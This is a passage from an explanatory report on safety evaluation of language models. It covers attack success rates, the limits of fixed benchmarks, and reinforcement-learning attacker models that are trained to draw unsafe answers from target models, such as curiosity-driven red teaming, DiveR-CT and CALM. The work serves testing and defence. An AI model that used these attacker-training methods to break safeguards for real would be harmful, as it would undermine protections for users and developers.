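# Reality-oriented safety evaluation of language models with attackers trained by multi-objective reinforcement learning

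## How language models are tested for unsafe answers

To test a language model for safety, testers send it inputs that might draw out a harmful answer and count how often it gives one. Developers use the count to look for weaknesses before release, and researchers use it to rank models and check whether a fix has worked. The inputs usually come from a prewritten list. Since at least 2022, some researchers have instead used a second language model, which writes the inputs and gets better at it through training.

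Ding, Zheng and colleagues presented Reality-Oriented Safety Evaluation (ROSE) in a preprint dated 17 June 2025. They argue that a safety test should resemble the situations in which people actually use a model, and they train a language model to write test inputs of that kind.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a public library runs a language model in the chat window on its website and instructs it never to reveal what other readers have borrowed. A tester types, "My neighbour took out a novel last week and loved it. Which one was it?" This message is the test prompt, and the model that answers it is the target model. A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether the answer broke the rule. If the tester sends 200 prompts and the judge marks 12 of the answers unsafe, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12 out of 200, or 6%.

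Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) express this in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A target system L turns a prompt P into a response R = L(P), and a judge J reads both the prompt and the response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The ASR is the average of these scores. Their notation also includes the target system's settings, such as its standing instructions and how randomly it chooses words. The library's 6% therefore applies to one model with one set of settings.

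Studies judge answers in different ways, and the choice of judge affects the measured attack success rate (ASR). In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers. They found that 39 used a specialised classifier, 35 asked another language model, 14 searched the answer for refusal phrases and 13 relied on people, with many papers combining several of these methods. Suppose the library's model declines to discuss other readers' loans but adds that fans of a certain Edinburgh detective would approve of the neighbour's taste. A search for refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, but a librarian would notice that it hints at what the neighbour borrowed. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same answers from two models, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their one human annotator's judgements gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0%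 for the two models.

The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a tester can send each prompt ten times and count a success if any of the ten answers leaks. A prompt with a 6% chance of success on each independent try then succeeds about 46% of the time, even though the library's model hasn't changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. An ASR estimates how often attacks succeed across a distribution of harmful requests, which testers often leave unstated. Two hundred questions about neighbours' novels yield an estimate for questions of that sort. Extending it to requests for readers' home addresses, or to the library's traffic on an ordinary Tuesday, would require a further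 argument.

### Where the prompts come from

The simplest source of test prompts is a fixed-prompt benchmark, a stored list that is sent unchanged to every model. This makes the test easy to repeat, and results are fairly easy to compare across models if the judge also stays the same. Wan and colleagues found that AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, was the dataset reused most often in the papers they reviewed. The next section covers what such a list can miss.

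People can also probe models by hand, which is usually called red teaming. *STAR* (2024), following the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs and threats to infrastructure. A human tester who gets the hint about the Edinburgh detective can follow it up, which no list can do. But probing by hand takes a lot of labour. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, which is a large number to produce by hand, though a machine could produce many more.

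Testing can be automated with an attacker model, a language model prompted or trained to write inputs that provoke unsafe answers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which the attacker writes a test prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier scores the reply. At first, the attacker was not trained for this task. Given only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, it generated half a million distinct questions. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered them, and the classifier marked 18,444 of its replies (3.7%) as offensive.

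Perez and colleagues compared questions written by paid human adversaries with questions written by their attacker models. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the models' questions. The researchers took this gap as a sign that people and machines find different failures, and did not conclude that people had become unnecessary. The sources of test prompts also overlap, since attacks written by people or machines can be saved as lists. Anthropic's hand-written attacks became a stored list when they were released, and Ding and colleagues saved more than 36,000 machine-written prompts as a dataset.

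Attacker models differ in whether they are given a harmful goal. Ding and colleagues call a method topic-based if it starts from a fixed goal and keeps rewording the request until the target model complies. In the library, the goal might be to find out what a named reader has borrowed. A topic-free attacker receives no goal, only a score for each attempt. It might discover that the model discloses readers' unpaid fines, even if nobody had listed that as a risk. But it can discover only the kinds of harm that the judge's rule covers, so the rule must count fines as private.

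Topic-based attackers are limited to their list of goals, while topic-free attackers tend to find one thing that works and repeat it, a problem called mode collapse. ROSE is topic-free, but its attacker model starts each attempt from a clean prompt, which is a short, harmless description of an everyday situation.

### Reinforcement learning, as far as it is needed here

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try actions and scoring the results. The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives a probability to each possible next action in any situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that for a language model, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the situation is the prompt plus what the model has written so far. In the evaluations this report covers, the policy is the attacker model. The target model only answers and does not change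 during training.

The reward is the score the attacker model receives, typically once per test prompt, after the target model has replied and the judge has assessed the reply. A leak might score 1 and a proper refusal 0.

Raw reward is a poor guide to what the policy should change, because some starting points are easier than others. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. A separate value network estimates the expected reward. If prompts about late returns score 0.2 on average and a new one scores 0.9, its advantage is 0.7, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat the choices that produced it. If the new prompt scores 0.1, its advantage is −0.1, and training makes those choices less likely.

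Left alone, this process goes wrong in a predictable way. The policy moves towards whatever the judge happens to score highly, which may be a single sentence endlessly repeated or a string of nonsense that confuses the judge. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the resulting goal as

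expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, it is computed from text that the policy writes. Each token's probability under the policy is divided by its probability under the reference model, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. A token with a probability of 50% under the policy and 10% under the reference model contributes log 5, about 1.6. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it change more to increase its reward. Perez and colleagues added such a penalty to stop their attacker from converging on one successful question.

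Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used recipe for the training steps themselves. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to get several updates out of each batch of attempts without letting any batch push the policy too far. For each action they compute a ratio r, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With A for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

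min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the stated range counts as the nearest end of the range. They suggest 0.2 for ε.

Suppose the attacker model chose the word "neighbour" with a probability of 10% and the prompt did better than expected. For this batch, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 12%. If the prompt had done worse than expected, lowering the probability would improve the objective only down to 8%. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. If the prompt did better than expected but other changes to the policy have lowered the word's probability to 5%, the unclipped term applies and training raises the probability again.

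The clipped version averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. The tasks didn't involve language models, but the failure came from a general problem, taking too large a step on too little evidence.

Clipping and the KL penalty both hold the policy back. Clipping compares the policy with its previous version, while the KL penalty, as Lambert describes it, compares it with the reference model, the one from which training began. With clipping alone, a word's probability can rise from 10% to 12% in one round and to 14.4% in the next, and after ten such rounds it is about 62%. The attacker model then uses that word in most of its prompts. Because each step is small, only the comparison with the reference model shows how large the total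 change is.

### More than one objective

The attacker model described so far maximises a single objective. A tester generally has several, and the problem is multi-objective when they can conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a wind turbine, whose parts wear out sooner when it runs at maximum power.

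Suppose the library compares three attacker models. The first gets an unsafe answer with 60% of its prompts but covers only two kinds of private information. The second succeeds with 20% and covers nine kinds, and the third succeeds with 15% and covers seven. The second dominates the third, meaning that it is better on both measures, so someone who cares only about these two measures should not pick the third. Neither of the first two dominates the other, since each is better on one measure. Options that no available alternative dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a Pareto trade-off is a move along it that gains on one objective and loses on another.

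Perez and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Their untrained attacker wrote varied questions that drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Training it with reinforcement learning and a weak KL penalty raised the rate above 40% but made the questions much more alike. Both methods were on the frontier. Fine-tuning the attacker on its earlier successes provoked offensive replies about as often as showing it a few of those successes as examples, but the questions were less varied, so there was little reason to use it.

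Models are commonly trained on several objectives by maximizing a weighted sum of them, and the list of weights is called a preference vector. Hayes and colleagues are wary of setting the weights in advance. Doubling the weight on a turbine's power output doesn't necessarily double the output, so an engineer who fixes the weights beforehand is guessing at the result. The engineer is also making a choice that should belong to the people affected by it.

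### What ROSE asks of a test

Ding and colleagues want test prompts to meet three criteria. They should adapt to the target model, so that the test keeps working as models improve without people rewriting it. They should cover many harmful topics, and rewording an old request does not count as a new topic. They should also be grounded in real contexts, with enough surrounding detail to resemble requests that could come up in use.

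These are reasonable aims, though a stored list will have trouble meeting the first. But none of them concerns how often a prompt occurs in use. The paper asserts that adversarial prompts "frequently emerge in practical deployments" but gives no figure. Realism in the paper's sense concerns what a prompt is about, so a question can have a believable setting, such as a late return or a chatty neighbour, even if no library user ever sends it.

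The library's 6% also doesn't measure how often the model will leak loan records in use, which depends partly on how often visitors ask about a neighbour's loans. If one visitor a year asks, the model will probably not leak any in ten years, but if a thousand a day ask questions like the tester's, it will leak about sixty times a day.

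## Why a fixed list of prompts can misjudge risk in use

The library could not turn its 6% into a forecast without knowing how often visitors ask about other people's loans. Most safety benchmarks leave out such information, and a fixed list of prompts can mislead in other ways.

### From a benchmark score to a rate in use

Sort the messages that a model receives into categories, with every message in exactly one. For each category c, the prevalence p_c is its share of all messages, and the failure rate f_c is the share of its messages that the model answers unsafely. Then

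rate of unsafe answers in use = Σ p_c × f_c

where Σ means the sum over all categories. Some unsafe answers do more damage than others, so an estimate of risk also needs a severity s_c, the average harm from one unsafe answer in the category:

risk = Σ p_c × f_c × s_c

A benchmark score is a sum of the same form, but it uses each category's share of the list instead of its prevalence, and the failure rate on the stored prompts instead of the rate on users' messages. If either substitute is very inaccurate, the score will usually be far from the failure rate in use.

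Suppose the library worries that its model might insult visitors who complain about a fine, and that it might reveal what another reader has borrowed. One message in 100 is a complaint about a fine, and one in 100,000 asks about somebody else's loans. The library tests two models with 100 prompts of each kind.

| | Insults in reply to complaints | Leaks in reply to loan questions | Benchmark score | Unsafe answers per million messages |
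|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 11% | 6% | 101 |
| Model B | 11% | 1% | 6% | 1,100 |

The scores are equal, but model B gives almost eleven times as many unsafe answers in use. (This assumes that the failure rates on the list hold for real visitors and that all other messages get safe answers.)

Accounting for severity can reverse which model is riskier. Model A leaks about one loan record per million messages and model B about one per ten million. The two models are equally risky if a leak does as much harm as 1,000 insults, and model A is riskier if a leak does more harm than that. Someone has to judge how many insults equal one leak in harm, because a list of prompts can't determine it.

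### Prompts that end up in training data

Prompts on a public list can end up in a model's training data. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 benchmarks of all kinds and lists contamination as one of their three main problems. Some models are trained on the test material, so they score higher than they would on similar new questions. Developers can also train on safety prompts deliberately, because a harmful request paired with a good refusal is useful training material.

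If a model has been trained on the listed prompts, the error normally makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a model fails on 10% of unfamiliar prompts but has learned to refuse half of the prompts on the list. It will fail on only 5% of the list, half its real failure rate. The effect may be smaller if the training data included the prompts without any refusals, as on a web page that only lists harmful requests, because such data doesn't show the model how to refuse.

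The size of the effect for safety prompts remains unclear. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) calls contamination "increasingly plausible" for public lists that never change, but does not quantify it. A worse score on newly written prompts is only weak evidence of contamination, because the new prompts may be harder.

### Topics missing from the list

A category that is not on the list adds nothing to the estimate, however often users raise it. No term in the sum can be negative, so leaving one out can only lower the estimated rate in use. (A benchmark's average score could move either way, depending on how well the model handles the missing topic.)

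Most safety benchmarks test only for harms that their designers already had in mind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. The researchers searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, read the abstracts, and coded the benchmarks in batches. They found nothing substantially new after the first 160, but continued to 210 to make sure. Two researchers first tested the coding rules on ten benchmarks, and then one researcher coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

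They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

- 170 benchmarks (81%) test known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a stored set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules).
- 33 look for new forms of a known risk. Tests that use an attacker model would mostly belong here.
- 5 test problems that other research fields have documented but safety testers rarely examine.
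- 2 look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. They stopped sampling when they found no new patterns, so the 210 benchmarks are not a random sample, and sorting them takes judgement. Still, the gap between 170 and 40 is large. They also found that 186 benchmarks (89%) use fixed data and only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out.

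A fixed list of risks can quickly become outdated. AIR-BENCH 2024 is a benchmark of 314 risks drawn from government and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) describes a program that searches 16 sources of government policy, such as the US Congress's website, for new rules about AI. A language model compares each rule with the existing risks and proposes a new risk if none of them fits, and people can then review the proposal. One run added 21 risks, including the theft of a model's parameters, autonomous cyber attacks and violations of children's privacy.

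This only partly fixes the problem, because a new rule shows that a government is worried about something, not that users ask for it. The program also won't find a risk that no government has written about.

### Equal weights for unequal prevalence

A list that gives common and rare requests the same weight can overstate or understate risk. In the library, the two sensitive kinds of message together make up about 1% of the traffic. Model A fails on 1% of those messages and model B on 11%. The benchmark score of 6% is six times model A's failure rate on these messages and about half of model B's.

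Yu and colleagues did this calculation for real models. They took refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged exchanges with ChatGPT, and computed

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper's main example is Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The table in the body of the paper mistakenly gives violence and extremism a frequency of 0.0115 per query and sexual content a frequency of 0.0012. Neither number follows from the others in its row. For violence, a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079 give 0.0015. For sexual content, a refusal rate of 0.848 and a prevalence of 0.0593 give 0.0090.

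The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and its products are correct. The main table appears to have swapped the refusal rates and products between these two rows, but not the prevalences.

| Category | Refusal rate in the appendix | Prevalence | Frequency printed in the main table | Recomputed from the main table's factors | Recomputed from the appendix's factors |
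|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

In the main table, violence is the most frequent problem by a wide margin. After the correction, sexual content ranks first with either set of factors, and with the appendix's factors it is almost ten times as frequent as violence. The general argument still holds, because refusal rates between 81% and 98% correspond to frequencies that differ about a thousandfold.

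Yu and colleagues add that the weighting "preserves model rankings". This is true within one category, where the weighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence, but the ranking can change when the categories are added up. In their appendix, which lists 20 models, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of prompts averaged over the four categories, and the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters refuses 83%. But Opus refuses 69% of the prompts about sexual content, by far the most common category, while Llama refuses 80%. The weighted frequencies add up to about 20 unsafe answers per thousand queries for Opus and about 14 for Llama.

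These figures don't measure harm, because the formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, and a model can discuss extremism without causing harm. The formula also assumes that users' messages are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's prompts in the same category. This is doubtful for sexual content, where a benchmark may include requests for illegal material while a user wants a love scene. Replaying real conversations, which a later section describes, avoids this assumption.

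The prevalences are also specific to one service. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample and say that they are aiming for order-of-magnitude estimates. A library's chatbot would presumably see much less than 6% sexual content. Prevalence may even depend on the model, because more people will ask a chatbot for erotica if they hear that it writes it.

### Pass or fail, however bad the failure

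Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a binary rate, the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for those levels in just 14. Because a binary rate counts every failure equally, it understates the risk from a few serious failures and overstates the risk from many trivial ones.

Yu and colleagues tried to put a price on one kind of failure. They imagined a chatbot with a thousand daily users and asked what copyright violations might cost its owner in a year, using these estimates:

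- GPT-4 Turbo complies with 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreaks in a benchmark.
- About 1% of queries are jailbreaks.
- About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit.
- The users send 3.65 million queries a year.
- A typical award of damages is $31,591.

Multiplied together and rounded to a power of ten, this gives about $10,000 a year.

Some of these numbers are very rough, as the researchers say. Nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the share of all jailbreaks, which probably makes the estimate too high. The damages figure of $31,591 makes the estimate too low, because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which describes a typical award. An expected loss needs the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise a great deal. Yu and colleagues report a spread from $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic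 scale, their ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected cost. Uncertainty about the size of awards affects the expected cost more than any plausible error in the benchmark's 0.6%.

Total harm also depends on how many people use a model. In a second example, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The burden estimate would help a health ministry decide which company to talk to first, but the risk per conversation is more useful to a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils.

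### New prompts and harder prompts

One way to deal with an ageing list is to write new prompts for every round of testing. Deniz and colleagues built SSP-Bench (safety, security and privacy) to do this automatically. For the safety part, a language model uses reports of real AI incidents and older collections of harmful requests to write short requests that a well-behaved model should refuse. Automatic checks then discard requests that are off topic, badly written or have no clear correct response.

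Three small models then answer the remaining candidates, and their results guide the next round of writing. If the models handle nearly everything safely, the generator makes the prompts harder. After eight rounds and some rewording of existing prompts, the pool held 4,656 candidates. A larger group of models answered them all, and the program selected 1,768 for the final test.

A prompt scores well in the selection if many models fail on it, if it separates the models, and if it differs from the prompts in older benchmarks and from those already selected. Separation counts most. If a share p of the models answers safely, the separation score is p × (1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when half of the models answer safely and zero when all of them do.

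Deniz and colleagues compared the results with scores on aiXamine, a leaderboard of fixed-prompt tests that their group had built earlier. Five well-known models scored at least 93% on aiXamine but refused or otherwise responded safely to fewer than 70% of the generated prompts.

| Model | Fixed prompts | Generated prompts, main judge | Generated prompts, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 92.6% |
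| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% | 90.2% |
| Grok 4 (the "fast" version) | 97.0% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 (a preview of Flash) | 93.1% | 55.5% | 94.5% |

The drop looks much smaller in the last column, which shows scores from the second judge, Llama Guard 4. This judge is more lenient, partly because it has no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation. The main judge's figures are also uncertain, because an appendix lists different rates for the same judge, with GPT-4o at 42.0% and Llama 3.3 at 26.3%. Gemma 3 27B goes from 85.5% in the main results to 13.5% in the appendix, which moves it from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. We can be fairly confident that a score in the high nineties on fixed prompts doesn't guarantee one on new prompts, but much less confident about how far the scores fall.

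The two rankings also disagreed. Deniz and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's τ, which checks whether both tests put each pair of models in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs agree, −1 if none do, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was −0.016 between the leaderboard's safety score and the generated test.

Their explanation is construct mixing, the averaging of tests that measure different things. The leaderboard's safety score combines nine tests. Seven check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and two run its answers through a filter for harmful language. Models that did well on the generated prompts tended to do well on the refusal tests but somewhat worse on the filter tests, so averaging all nine hid the agreement. With the refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670, meaning that about five in six pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

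It is harder to understand why careful models should do badly on the filter tests. Deniz and colleagues suggest that a model that refuses writes little for the filter to score. But a short refusal contains nothing harmful, so it should pass. The size of the effect also depends on which models are compared. For ten models that also appear on the HELM Safety leaderboard, the full nine-test average had a τ of 0.467 with the generated test. Even so, the advice to report the two kinds of test separately is sound, because the sum over categories makes sense only if "failure" means the same thing in each of them.

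Harder prompts are not necessarily more representative of what users send. Suppose people make 1,000 different harmful requests, all equally often. Every model refuses 950 of them, and half of the models fail on each of the other 50. The average failure rate is 2.5%. A program that selects prompts that divide the models will pick those 50, on which the failure rate is 50%. The low scores on SSP-Bench are therefore partly a result of how the program chose the prompts.

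Deniz and colleagues start from real incidents and ask their generator for short messages like those real users type. Two people who labelled 200 of the safety prompts agreed on 93.5% of them. These steps help make each prompt plausible and its label reliable, but, like ROSE's criteria, they don't measure how often users make such requests. That frequency hardly matters for telling models apart, where hard prompts are the right choice, but it matters a lot for estimating how often models give unsafe answers in use. An attacker model rewarded for unsafe answers is also biased towards hard prompts, so comparing ROSE's success rates with those of fixed benchmarks requires the same caution.

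### When the prompt never reaches the model

Naphade and colleagues also rewrote the old AIR-BENCH prompts and tested 14 models. Each model received 2,680 prompts, two for each of the 335 risks in each of four languages. A judge gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in every category. The other models' scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

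The perfect scores came from the moderation filters in both companies' interfaces, which blocked every prompt before the model could process it. Such scores may be the right measure for somebody who uses the service as it is, but they don't show how the model would respond to a request that the filter doesn't recognise.

The failure rate of such a service is the share of harmful prompts that get past the filter, multiplied by the model's failure rate on those prompts. In this test the share was zero, so the result is compatible with any failure rate for the model. If users word harmful requests differently and 10% of those requests get past the filter, and the model fails on half of the ones that do, the service's failure rate is 5% despite its perfect test score.

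A filter so strict that it blocked every message, including questions about opening hours, would also score 1.00. Naphade and colleagues note that the filters may block harmless requests, but they didn't measure how often.

### What a fixed list does well

A fixed list makes it much easier to tell why a score has changed. If the tester sends the same 200 prompts in March and in September, a difference in the score can't come from the prompts. The tester still has to keep everything else the same, or at least record it. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model, the date of access, the settings, the standing instructions and the version of the judge.

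Naphade and colleagues wanted to know whether their new prompts were harder than the English prompts in AIR-BENCH 2024. They couldn't use the published scores for the older prompts because that benchmark's designers had used a different judge, so they sent those prompts to all 14 models again and scored the answers with the new judge. On average, the models scored 0.06 lower on the new prompts, but some scores changed much more. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and from fourth place to ninth.

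Giving every model the same prompts also makes comparisons easier to interpret. If each model faces an attacker trained specially against it, a lower success rate could mean that the model is safer or that the attacker's training went badly. The shared prompts can be new, as in SSP-Bench, which generates prompts and sends the same ones to every model. Three independent runs ranked the models almost identically, with an average τ of 0.93. The agreement of 0.670 between the old refusal tests and the generated prompts suggests that old lists still order models reasonably well, even where their scores are too high.

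A tester can also correct for prevalence while keeping the list, and Yu and colleagues mention two ways to do so. The first is to choose prompts in proportion to how often users send them, but this works badly for rare requests. In the library, complaints about fines are a thousand times as common as questions about other people's loans, so a proportional list of 200 prompts would probably contain no loan questions. The second is to test each category with plenty of prompts and then weight the results by how common each category is. The library can count both kinds of message in its chat logs and update the weights every month without rerunning the test.

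## Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

Weighting a list of test prompts by prevalence accounts for how often users send each kind of message, but it can't add kinds that the list lacks. An attacker model writes its own prompts, so it can find failures that the list misses. Whether it finds them depends on its training reward, and the simplest reward tends to produce an attacker that writes nearly the same prompt repeatedly.

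### One training step

Suppose the library trains an attacker model against the model in its chat window. The attacker first receives a short starting text, such as an instruction to write something a visitor might ask, and continues it with a question about a neighbour's novel. The target model answers, and the judge estimates a 90% chance that the answer leaks a loan record. If that is better than the attacker's usual score, the training algorithm makes every token of the question slightly more likely. Then the attacker writes its next prompt. (In practice, the algorithm works through prompts in batches.)

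The attacker learns only from the target's answers, without access to the target's parameters. A tester can therefore train the attacker against a model that a company offers only as an online service, though the queries may be expensive.

The reward can be a function of the judge's score. Perez and colleagues took r, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply was offensive, and used −log(1 − r) as the reward, except that any prompt without a question mark received −3. Raising r from 0 to 0.9 adds 2.3 to the reward, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.99. An attacker can therefore gain as much reward by making the classifier more certain that a reply is offensive as by provoking the offensive reply in the first place.

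### Why attackers repeat themselves

Perez and colleagues maximised this reward minus the KL penalty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective as the average of

R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the attacker model, π_ref is the reference model, y is the target's answer and R(y) is the score for how unsafe the answer is. Perez and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α, which corresponds to β = α/(1 − α).

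With α at 0.4, their attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries. With α at 0.3, the attacker provoked offensive replies more often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it repeatedly asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

This mode collapse happens partly because training maximises the attacker's average score. For example, if we ignore the penalty and three questions to the library's model score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, an attacker that asks all three equally often averages 0.83, while one that asks only the first averages 0.9. The attacker therefore raises its average by 0.07 when it stops asking the other two questions, even though both produce real leaks.

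The penalty softens this effect. As Yun, St-Charles and colleagues show in *Active Attacks* (2025), the best policy under the penalty gives each prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) × exp( R / β )

where R is now the average score of the target's answers to x. Take two questions that are equally likely under the reference model and score 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 1, the best policy asks the first about 1.1 times as often as the second. With β = 0.01, it asks the first about 22,000 times as often.

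Two questions with equal scores would keep their original proportions under this formula, so an attacker at the optimum would still generate both. Training often falls short of this optimum because the attacker learns only from prompts it has generated. If it happens to generate one question first, that question becomes more likely and displaces the other before the other is scored. Once the expected reward has risen to match that question's score, repeating it brings no further gain, but the attacker has no incentive to generate a new one either.

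Hong and colleagues point out that raising β is a poor solution because it keeps the attacker close to the reference model, which may be bad at finding failures.

### Adding variety to the objective

Several groups have changed the objective to keep the attacker searching. *RedTopic* (2025), the ROSE paper under a later title, uses three of the resulting methods as baselines: curiosity-driven red teaming, DiveR-CT and CALM.

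Hong and colleagues devised curiosity-driven red teaming, which maximises the average of

R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E × log π(x) + Σ λ_i × B_i(x)

The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts with a low probability under the current policy. It is 6.9 × λ_E for a prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 2.3 × λ_E for one with a probability of 1 in 10. The B terms are novelty bonuses, which shrink as a prompt's wording or meaning gets closer to that of prompts from earlier in training (the next section covers how to measure this). An attacker could receive the entropy bonus by choosing evenly among fifty old questions, but its novelty bonuses would shrink as the questions recurred.

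The entropy bonus also partly counteracts the KL penalty. It changes the factor π_ref(x) in the formula for the best policy to π_ref(x) raised to the power β/(β + λ_E). If the two weights are equal, that power is one half. For a string that is 10,000 times less likely than a normal sentence under the reference model, this factor then lowers its relative probability only 100-fold. Many of the strings that become more likely as a result are nonsense, which helps explain why the method also rewards prompts for not being gibberish.

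In Hong and colleagues' first experiment, the attacker and the target were both GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the attacker added a few words to truncated film reviews. The curiosity-driven attacker provoked about as many toxic continuations as one trained with plain reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied in both wording and meaning. However, the researchers measured variety with much the same similarity scores they had used as rewards, which weakens the evidence that the prompts were more varied.

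Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, object to maximising unsafety at all. A tester gains little from an answer that scores 0.96 instead of 0.83, especially as the score often reflects only the classifier's confidence. (Under Perez and colleagues' formula, the first answer would earn 1.8 times as much as the second.) DiveR-CT keeps the entropy and novelty bonuses and the KL penalty as its objective, and turns unsafety into a constraint:

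maximise the remaining terms, subject to: average unsafety ≥ threshold

To enforce the constraint, training adds λ × (average unsafety − threshold) to the objective. While the average is below the threshold, λ rises, which increases the reward for unsafe answers. Once the average is above it, λ falls towards zero, and variety counts for more of the reward. A second constraint limits gibberish in the same way. Because the constraints apply to averages, DiveR-CT doesn't quite treat all sufficiently unsafe answers alike. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.9 makes up for one that scores 0.1.

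Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in the novelty bonus for meaning, which compares each prompt with all earlier ones. Suppose the attacker has written 9,999 prompts and then writes one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. If it repeats that prompt, the average similarity rises only from 0.1 to 0.10009, so the copy earns almost the full bonus. DiveR-CT compares a prompt only with its nearest neighbours in the history. With a single neighbour, the similarity would rise to 1 at the first repetition.

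At comparable attack success rates, DiveR-CT produced more varied prompts than the older methods. The adjustable weight mattered most against Llama models with stronger safety training. Against these models, the success rate of curiosity-driven red teaming fell sharply with its usual fixed weight on unsafety, while DiveR-CT could still steer towards a chosen rate.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, deal with an earlier stage of the search, when the attacker has not yet provoked anything and every prompt scores close to zero. Their objective is

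unsafety + λ_I × novelty of tokens − λ_KL × KL penalty

The novelty term adds a bonus for each token as the attacker writes it, so the attacker has a reward to learn from before its first success. The bonus is larger for tokens in little-explored regions. It draws on the theory of policy covers, which are collections of policies that together have explored as widely as possible.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains a standard way to estimate such rarity with two neural networks. Both start with random parameters. The first never changes, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the inputs seen so far. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs, which is small for familiar inputs, because the second network has trained on them, and large for unfamiliar ones.

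The main result is that an attacker built on GPT-2 could provoke failures in the much larger Llama-3-8B. In one task, the attacker had to make the target name particular US senators, and in another it had to elicit derogatory statements about them. The published examples make this less impressive. Some of the prompts in the first task are strings of broken words, which are an easy way to earn a bonus for rare tokens. In the second task, most of the example prompts already contain an accusation, and the target only finishes the sentence.

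### Choosing the goals first

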